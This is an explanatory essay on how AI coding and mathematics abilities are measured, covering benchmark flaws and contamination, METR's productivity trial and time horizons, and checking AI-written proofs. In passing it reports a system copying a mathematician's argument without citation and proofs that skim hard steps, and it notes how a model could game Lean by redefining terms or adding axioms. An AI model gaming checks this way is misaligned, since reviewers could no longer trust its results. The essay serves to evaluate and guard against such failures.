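Each problem in SWE-bench, released in 2023, starts from a GitHub issue, which is a report of a bug or a request for a feature. The issues come from 12 open-source Python projects whose programmers have already resolved them. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. A program runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One set failed on the old code and should now pass. The other set passed on the old code and is run again to check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

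Many of the original SWE-bench problems were vague or had unfair tests. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original problems to 33.2% on the new set.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified reached 74.9% by August 2025 but only 80.9% six months later. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were due to limitations in the models. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

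In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, the tests for one issue import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions, so a programmer who fixes the problem but picks another name fails. In 26 others, the tests covered more than the description. One set checks fixes for three bugs in a mathematical function, but the description given to the model mentions only one.

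Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass any of them without inside knowledge, the highest score attainable without it would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record. A benchmark is saturated when the leading scores are so close to the highest attainable one that it can no longer separate better models from worse. Anyone who assumed that the highest attainable score was 100% would have thought SWE-bench Verified was still far from saturated. The hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, later became saturated too.

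Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. It reasoned that each project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, had approved the original fix, and that three engineers had checked each problem. But the maintainers' approval shows only that the original fix was good, and the tests may still reject a different good fix. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

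### Finding out what a model has already seen

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, the project being tested, had added this parameter around version 4.1. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the entire rise in the top score over the previous six months. Memorization may not explain the entire rise, because older models may have solved some of the same problems, and a model can pass a strict test with a lucky guess.

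Contamination is hard to avoid in a benchmark like this, because GitHub holds the issues, the fixes and the release notes, and developers train models on all of them. To test for it, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about each problem, with different wordings, for up to 15 turns. OpenAI used another model to rate how much the answers revealed, then checked the worst cases to make sure that GPT-5's questions hadn't given too much away. Given a problem's identifier and part of its description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that the fix had added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original file word for word. Gemini 3 Flash needed only the identifier to reproduce details of both the description and the fix.

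Word-for-word recall of this kind proves that a model met the problem in training. A model that can't recite the fix may still remember something useful, though, so a negative result is weak. Recall also doesn't reveal how many points the model gained from it. Other methods have different gaps:

- Searching the training data for test items, as OpenAI did with GPT-3's sums, requires access to that data and misses rewordings.
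- Changing the items, as Mirzadeh's team did with school mathematics problems, can expose remembered answers, but the changed items may also be harder.
- Comparing a model's scores on issues from before and after its training data ends gives an estimate in points, provided the two groups are equally difficult.

Benchmark designers can also put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in their files so that developers can find and remove those files before training. That would have helped little here, since the same fixes appear without the string on the projects' own pages.

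OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. With its questioning method, OpenAI found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro too, but much less, and no model reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI was not neutral, since its models competed for the top score, but it published the faulty tests and the fixes that models recalled, including its own model's, so other people can check them.

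### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

Even if a change passes the tests, a project's maintainers must approve it before adding it to the project. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), human maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because of poor code quality or broken conventions. The tests were too lenient about these problems, but too strict when they denied a model credit for an unexpected function name. These errors don't cancel out, because undeserved credit on one problem doesn't make up for credit wrongly denied on another.

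Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tried to measure the maintainers' standard directly. (An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a command line.) In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked of each change, "Would the maintainer actually merge this PR?" (a pull request, or proposed change to a project). For the second version, described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task writing problems and grading criteria for projects they maintain. A change that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. The previous version's criteria cover correct behaviour, damage to existing features, style and the project's conventions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page.

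The instructions in FrontierCode tasks are incomplete on purpose. A task may describe a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a parallel part, and a thorough programmer would find and fix both. By contrast, a problem in another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, specifies which features the program can leave out and requires it to run at least 5,000 times faster than an existing program.

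Cognition tested the same models on the old and new versions:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 (%) | FrontierCode 2.0 (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | 26.5 |

The new version has larger tasks, with 43% more blocking criteria. Every score fell, but by very different amounts. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 grew from about 10 points to nearly 28, so the new version separates models much better. Cognition's own SWE-2, which had been ahead of Grok and Gemini, fell behind both.

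These scores combine how many tasks a model clears with how much credit it earns on them, so they are not the percentage of changes that a maintainer would merge. A model could score 45.5% by clearing the blocking criteria on half the tasks and earning 91% of the available credit on those, or by clearing them on 60% and earning about 76%. The standard may also be higher than the one that human programmers meet. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers often found subtle faults in the original. Giving human programmers the same brief instructions would show how demanding the criteria are.

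### A trial with and without AI

Neither benchmark measures whether AI saves programmers time. METR tested this with a randomised trial in the first half of 2025, which Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

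When allowed to use AI, most of the developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long they had worked. METR paid them $150 an hour. The tasks took about two hours on average.

In simplified form, the analysis was

log T = α + βA + γ log F

T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the developer's forecast of the time needed without AI. Including F removes much of the noise caused by differences in task size. The effect of allowing AI is e^β − 1, which came to a 19% increase in task time, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

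The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. They thought a task that would have taken two hours without AI had taken about 1 hour 36 minutes with it, when the real average was closer to 2 hours 23 minutes. Economists and machine learning researchers whom METR asked for predictions were further off, expecting savings of nearly 40%. Surveys of programmers' own estimated time savings are therefore weak evidence, though this trial doesn't show that people always overestimate them.

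The recordings suggest that developers using AI spent less time writing code and looking for information, but more time writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

Critics objected that 16 developers were too few. The interval excludes zero, but only just, and it doesn't measure how other types of programmers would have done. These developers knew their projects extremely well, so the AI could add little to what they knew, and their projects had high standards that nobody had fully written down. A beginner, or an expert working on unfamiliar code, might have gained time. METR agreed, and wrote that the results don't show that AI fails to speed up most developers.

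Another objection was that over half the developers had not used Cursor before the trial. The only developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked faster with AI. That could mean the others needed practice, but one person could have been faster for many reasons.

### Why METR had to change the trial

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who contributed over 800 tasks. This time the original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result establishes a speedup by itself. METR still thought it likely that AI was helping developers more than it had in early 2025, and that the new trial had underestimated the benefit.

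Some developers declined to join the study because they had become unwilling to work without AI, and METR had also lowered the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save 25% of the time across all ten. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, it saves only about 8% on the remaining six. Random assignment can't correct this, since it happens after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit.

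Measuring time had also become harder. In early 2025 a developer usually worked with the AI on one task at a time. By the end of the year, some developers had agents working on several tasks at once, and it was unclear how much of a developer's hour to count toward each task.

METR therefore decided to redesign the experiment. Testers can assign people or whole weeks to work without AI, or choose the tasks themselves, so that developers can't hold any back. But it's even harder to recruit developers for a week without AI, and tasks chosen by testers are less like a developer's own work. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions another approach, which is to automatically analyse transcripts of coding agents and estimate the time saved. That doesn't require anyone to give up AI, but somebody has to guess how long the work would have taken without it. Developers may also give an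 agent small jobs that they would never have done by hand, and the time those jobs would have taken shouldn't count as saved.

The 19% figure therefore describes certain experts using the tools of early 2025, not those of late 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November that suggested AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. The speed of AI progress is a much broader measure than the time a programmer needs for one task, so comparing the two numbers can't show how much the effect on programmers has changed.

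### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's other approach describes a model's ability in units of human time. It pays skilled people to do a collection of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. Then it runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of time, which means that the odds of success on a task that takes people time t are

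(h/t)^k

where k controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are 1 to 1, or 50%, and h is the model's time horizon. Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and k is 1. It would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 67% of two-hour tasks, 33% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Someone who needs 80% reliability should therefore expect it only on tasks of up to an hour.

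A model with a horizon of four hours may finish its work in minutes. The horizon also doesn't show that the model can replace a person for half a day, because the tasks come with clear instructions and, usually, a way to check the result.

METR put the longest horizon at about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing about tenfold a year. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months would mean doubling every 4.2 months, but those two horizons were measured on different sets of tasks.

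### Running out of long tasks

To estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and these have become scarce. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Weeks later, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the benchmark was nearly saturated and that the human times for many of the longest tasks were only guesses. She reports that Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take people over eight hours. Because the model regularly failed so few tasks, the data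 could rule out a short horizon much better than a long one.

Her forecasts show how hard it is to predict from the trend. In January she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40. After the result for Opus 4.6, she no longer thought it very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. The November figure of 27 hours is much closer to her first forecast than to her revised one, though the harder tasks make the comparison inexact.

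New long tasks are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks. If horizons really double every 3.6 months, a model with a 27-hour horizon would be followed within four months by one with a 54-hour horizon, which is longer than the new tasks.

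The human times are uncertain as well. METR takes the average time of the people who succeeded at a task and treats it as exact. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data without that assumption. Counting the people who tried and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

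The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because if every human time is too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor too, and the ratio between models stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task could change the doubling time. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, their times would be too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

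A constant doubling time also needn't mean constant progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots with each horizon so that readers can judge its construct validity.

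### How all the results can be right

The benchmarks, the trial and the time horizons support different claims:

| Evidence | Work | Measure of success | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, to February 2026 | 500 resolved issues in Python projects | Hidden tests pass | Models can fix many real issues well enough to pass tests; the exact rate is unreliable |
| FrontierCode 2.0, October 2026 | Larger changes with incomplete instructions | Maintainers' criteria | Models working alone often fall short of a strict maintainer's standard |
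| METR's trial, early 2025 | 246 tasks in projects that the developers knew well | Time until the developer finished | AI tools of that period slowed these developers down |
| METR's time horizons, to November 2026 | Self-contained tasks that skilled people have also done | Mostly automatic scoring | Models can complete much longer tasks of this type than they could a year earlier |

The apparent conflict in 2025 largely disappears when the tasks are measured on the same scale. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to resolve issues in METR's own code, because the contractors had to learn how the code worked. Most of the human times used to calculate models' horizons also come from people new to the code. A task that took a developer in the trial two hours might therefore count as 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale. The best models of March 2025 had a horizon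 of about one hour, which gave no reason to expect that they could do such tasks alone.

A model that often fails can still save time if trying it is quick. Suppose a task takes 120 minutes by hand, and prompting the AI and checking its work takes 48 minutes. If the AI succeeds 40% of the time and the developer does the task by hand when it fails, the average is 48 + 0.6 × 120 = 120 minutes, the same as without AI. At that success rate, the developer loses time if checking takes any longer. If the AI succeeds 80% of the time, the average falls to 72 minutes. A developer can therefore go from losing time to saving a lot of it as models improve, and a benchmark score alone can't show when that happens because it leaves out the time spent checking.

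How easily work can be checked also matters for training models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a recent speedup mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reward the model for correct ones. Kinniment and colleagues report that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks, and are improving on tasks that are hard to score. But when METR had models design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

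*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal AI use to argue that the gap between benchmarks and real work is enormous. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Ratios this large are a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as a prediction about office work. However, Naam compares the internal figures with estimates derived from a general index of model ability, not with horizons that METR measured for those models, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation. To find out how much, METR could time outside contractors on a random sample of the companies' internal tasks and run the same models on those tasks.

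## Research mathematics, where one checked result can be enough

A correct proof establishes its theorem no matter who wrote it, whereas a maintainer can reject code that passes every test. Nobody produces a long proof by luck. If a model proves one theorem that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, that shows models can do research-level mathematics at least once. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls results of this kind an "existence proof". Companies publicise their best results, and that kind of selection made GPT-3's examples misleading as evidence of reliability, but it doesn't weaken a claim that a model can do something at least once.

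Somebody still has to check that the proof is correct, that it proves the intended statement, and that the result is new. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced a success without checking whether the result was new.

### Ten solutions that were already in print

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists at erdosproblems.com. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote in a post he later deleted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", Fortune (2025) reported. GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, and Bloom had listed them as open because he didn't know of those papers. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, an earlier post by the mathematician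 Mark Sellke had said only that the problems were "listed as open".

The error was in the claim that the results were new, so checking the proofs more carefully would not have caught it. The episode still supports a weaker existence claim, that GPT-5 could find solutions in the literature that the keeper of the list had missed.

### Questions whose answers nobody had published

A tester can rule out this kind of mistake by asking questions whose answers have never appeared anywhere. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians did so in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They published ten questions from their own research that they had already answered, each with a proof of about five pages or less. They kept the answers encrypted for about a week while anyone interested tried the questions on AI systems.

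They called this an experiment, not a benchmark, partly because ten questions were too few for a benchmark. The results were also hard to interpret. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that some submitted solutions were nearly impossible to check, and that it was sometimes unclear how much of the work the AI had done. OpenAI, quoted in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, said its staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, although the rules did not allow such help.

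In the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the tests themselves. They gave four systems ten new problems, with up to 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it needed, at most, corrections so routine that the referee wouldn't have to see it again. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best single system got "six or seven" right.

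The contributors had also recorded beforehand what was new in their own proofs, which made it easier to judge how the systems succeeded. Richard Schwartz set a problem about strips of paper twisted into Möbius bands. He wrote that a good graduate student who knew his earlier paper could solve it fairly quickly, but that it might take years without the paper. Three systems solved it, all by adapting the earlier paper. One copied parts of his argument almost line by line, down to the labels, without citing him. On a problem about random processes, one system impressed the referees with a correct proof quite different from the human one. Both results are successes, but only the second is good evidence that a model can find its own approach.

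A third round followed in October, with proofs of up to 12 pages instead of 8. *Frontier AI Systems Solve up to 9/10 Problems in First Proof Benchmark* (First Proof, 2026) reports that the best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems. ProofCouncil is a program that calls several models many times and checks their work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own. The whole test cost $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for Astra.

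A score of nine out of ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%. ProofCouncil's lead of two problems doesn't establish that it is better than Astra. If each had an 80% chance of solving any such problem, their scores on ten would still differ by at least two about 39% of the time. OpenAI's entry solved seven problems, up from five in June, but the questions were different, and chance alone would produce a change at least that large about half the time. Ten questions are too few for comparisons like these, but they are enough to establish that current systems can prove unpublished results in several fields.

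### Famous conjectures and who checked them

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős, who had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points arranged in a suitable square grid give slightly more than n pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The model constructed arrangements with more than n^(1+δ) pairs, for some fixed δ above zero.

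The newsletter Natural 20 reports that Sellke and a colleague at OpenAI gave the model the conjecture and asked whether Erdős was right. The model produced the proof "in one shot", and people then improved the presentation. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof and explained it in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). One of them was Bloom, who had corrected OpenAI seven months earlier. Another, Daniel Litt, called the proof the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found "exciting in itself", according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026).

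Few people had looked for a counterexample because most believed the conjecture. Jacob Tsimerman, also one of the nine, told Scientific American that AI systems can explore difficult approaches for longer than mathematicians can without being overwhelmed (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*). Several experts said that proving Erdős right would have been mathematically richer.

The Jacobian conjecture was disproved in July. It concerns polynomial maps, which take a list of numbers and compute a new list from them using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture said that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial map must reverse the original. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map in three variables that meets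 this condition but that no polynomial map reverses. He had used the company's model Claude Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*.

Anyone can check this result with two calculations. One shows that the determinant is constant, and the other shows that the map sends two different points to the same point, which no reversible map can do. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* verifies the map with a few lines of Mathematica. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verifies it in the proof checker Isabelle, and checks in Lean appeared on the day of the announcement. The mathematician Terence Tao remarked in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force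 search.

Models have since gone further. In six papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. The conjecture said that any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, with no creases. The papers construct "exotic" spheres that match it only continuously, and one is enough to refute the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) reports that the main result has a Lean proof, like October's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis.

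### What Lean leaves for people to check

A small program called the kernel checks each step of a Lean proof. A proof could still pass without proving the intended theorem, for instance if the model redefines a term so that the theorem becomes trivial, or adds the desired conclusion as an axiom. To guard against this in *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom compared each submission with a trusted copy of the statement, allowed only Lean's three standard axioms, and reran the whole proof through the kernel on a separate system.

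People still have to check that the Lean statement matches what mathematicians meant. One Erdős problem uses the word "density", which has several technical meanings. An AI system disproved the statement under one meaning and proved part of it under another, but it remains open under a third. Lean also can't determine whether a theorem is new, so the ten proofs of October 2025 would all have passed if OpenAI had translated them into Lean.

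### How many problems were tried

In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao states the claim about AI's mathematical ability without specifying amounts: some AI tools will, "at some expense" and with some human supervision, accomplish some research tasks with some success rate and at some level of quality. A published proof establishes the claim for at least one task, but leaves open the expense, amount of supervision, success rate and level of quality. Adamczewski and Bloom add that companies announce successes without saying how many problems the AI attempted.

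When OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in October 2026, it said it had tried about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model did much more than find exceptions to rules.

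The average result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. This average excludes failed attempts. If each failed attempt took just as long, each published result required about 32 hours in total. The average is also a poor guide to the computation used for the most famous result, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, because OpenAI obtained it by a different procedure.

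Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI said most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, people steered the model very little on those problems. But Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten.

Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs like these normal in advanced mathematics. These counts don't include how often the model offered a wrong proof for one of the other 3,600 or so problems and how often it reported failure. A user without a proof checker needs to know this, because finding a mistake can take an expert hours. In First Proof's June test, one system tried to prove the opposite of the right answer, and another relied on a false lemma. Referees complained that solutions often covered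 the routine steps in detail and skimmed over the hardest ones. In October, First Proof began to deduct points for wrong answers, which gave systems a reason to leave questions blank. Anthropic's system left some blank, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). Every answer from the one system built on a freely downloadable model contained major errors.

Other researchers have tested models on sets of problems that they fixed in advance. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) covers every Erdős problem that volunteers had translated into Lean. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, drew 200 conjectures at random from recent papers and gave OpenAI's models up to three attempts at each. The results differ enormously:

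| Test | Problems tried | Solved | What checked the answers | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof search, May 2026 | 353 Erdős statements | 9 | Lean | A few hundred dollars per problem |
| OpenAI's release, October 2026 | About 4,000 | About 234 in full, 100 in part | Lean for 42% of results | Three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result |
| Jenne and colleagues, October 2026 | 200 | 105 | The same models | $1 to $3 per conjecture |
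| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 | Lean | Up to $300 per problem |
| First Proof, third round, best system | 10 | 9 | Expert referees | $1,888 in total |

Most of this variation probably comes from the choice of problems and the strictness of the checking. The 105 solutions in Jenne's sample passed review by a new copy of the model that wrote them, which may miss the same errors. Some also depend on careless wording in the conjectures. One refutes a conjecture with the trivial group, which has a single element, and another uses a graph with a single point, which the model labelled a "literal counterexample". The mathematicians who posed those conjectures had probably meant to exclude such cases. Even the strictest count needs interpretation, since Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine solved statements in the first row came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously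 resolved.

### A score of 97.6% and a score of 3%

Epoch AI designed FrontierMath to measure the share of problems a model can solve. A program can check the answers because each is a number or formula that the problem's author already knows. Each problem in Tier 4, the hardest part, took a professor or postdoctoral researcher several weeks to develop. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved 13% of the problems in one run, and that it solved 17% at least once across two runs. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

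Between the two results, in June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43, according to Digital Applied (2026). These changes can't explain a rise from 5% to nearly 98%, because most of the problems were sound from the start.

Contamination is a more serious concern, since OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions. But in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, an earlier OpenAI model scored 25% on those 28 problems and 55% on the 20 that Epoch AI had kept secret. The difference was not statistically significant, but if the model had benefited from OpenAI's access, it should have scored higher on the 28. Astra missed only about one problem in the whole set, so it must have solved nearly all the secret ones.

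The same model solved only two of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős, or 3%. Bloom chose these in August 2026 as the most difficult and interesting Erdős problems still open. Astra had one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proofs in Lean. The result probably understates its mathematical ability, because a model can find the right argument and still fail to translate it into Lean. Even so, the model's near-perfect score on questions that experts had already answered was a poor guide to how often it could solve open problems.

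The low score was also a poor guide to whether AI could solve the other 66 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October. Many of the solutions were in OpenAI's October release.

Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and its rank measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, so the records prove that AI can help push an existing method further. AI has not settled whether ranks have any upper limit, but that is weak evidence of a lasting limit on its abilities, because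 mathematicians haven't settled the question either.

### An enzyme system and a dispute over credit

Establishing what a model contributed can be much harder outside mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does.

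Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reports that he did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026).

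The enzyme system may well be real, and other scientists can check by looking for the same genes in the databases and testing the enzymes in a laboratory. Those tests can't show who found it first or how much the agents did on their own. If Anthropic's account is accurate, what the Copenhagen team typed could not have been used in Claude's training or by Anthropic's biologists, and two groups may have found the same thing in the same public data. But that wouldn't answer Mestre's point about guidance, because biologists can steer a search towards a promising family of genes without seeing anyone else's work.

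Anthropic could address that point by publishing the agents' full instructions and logs, including any runs that found nothing. Outside researchers could then repeat the search with the same model, telling it only to look for unknown enzyme systems. They would have to use a version trained before the announcement and block its access to later reports, or it might find the answer in the news.
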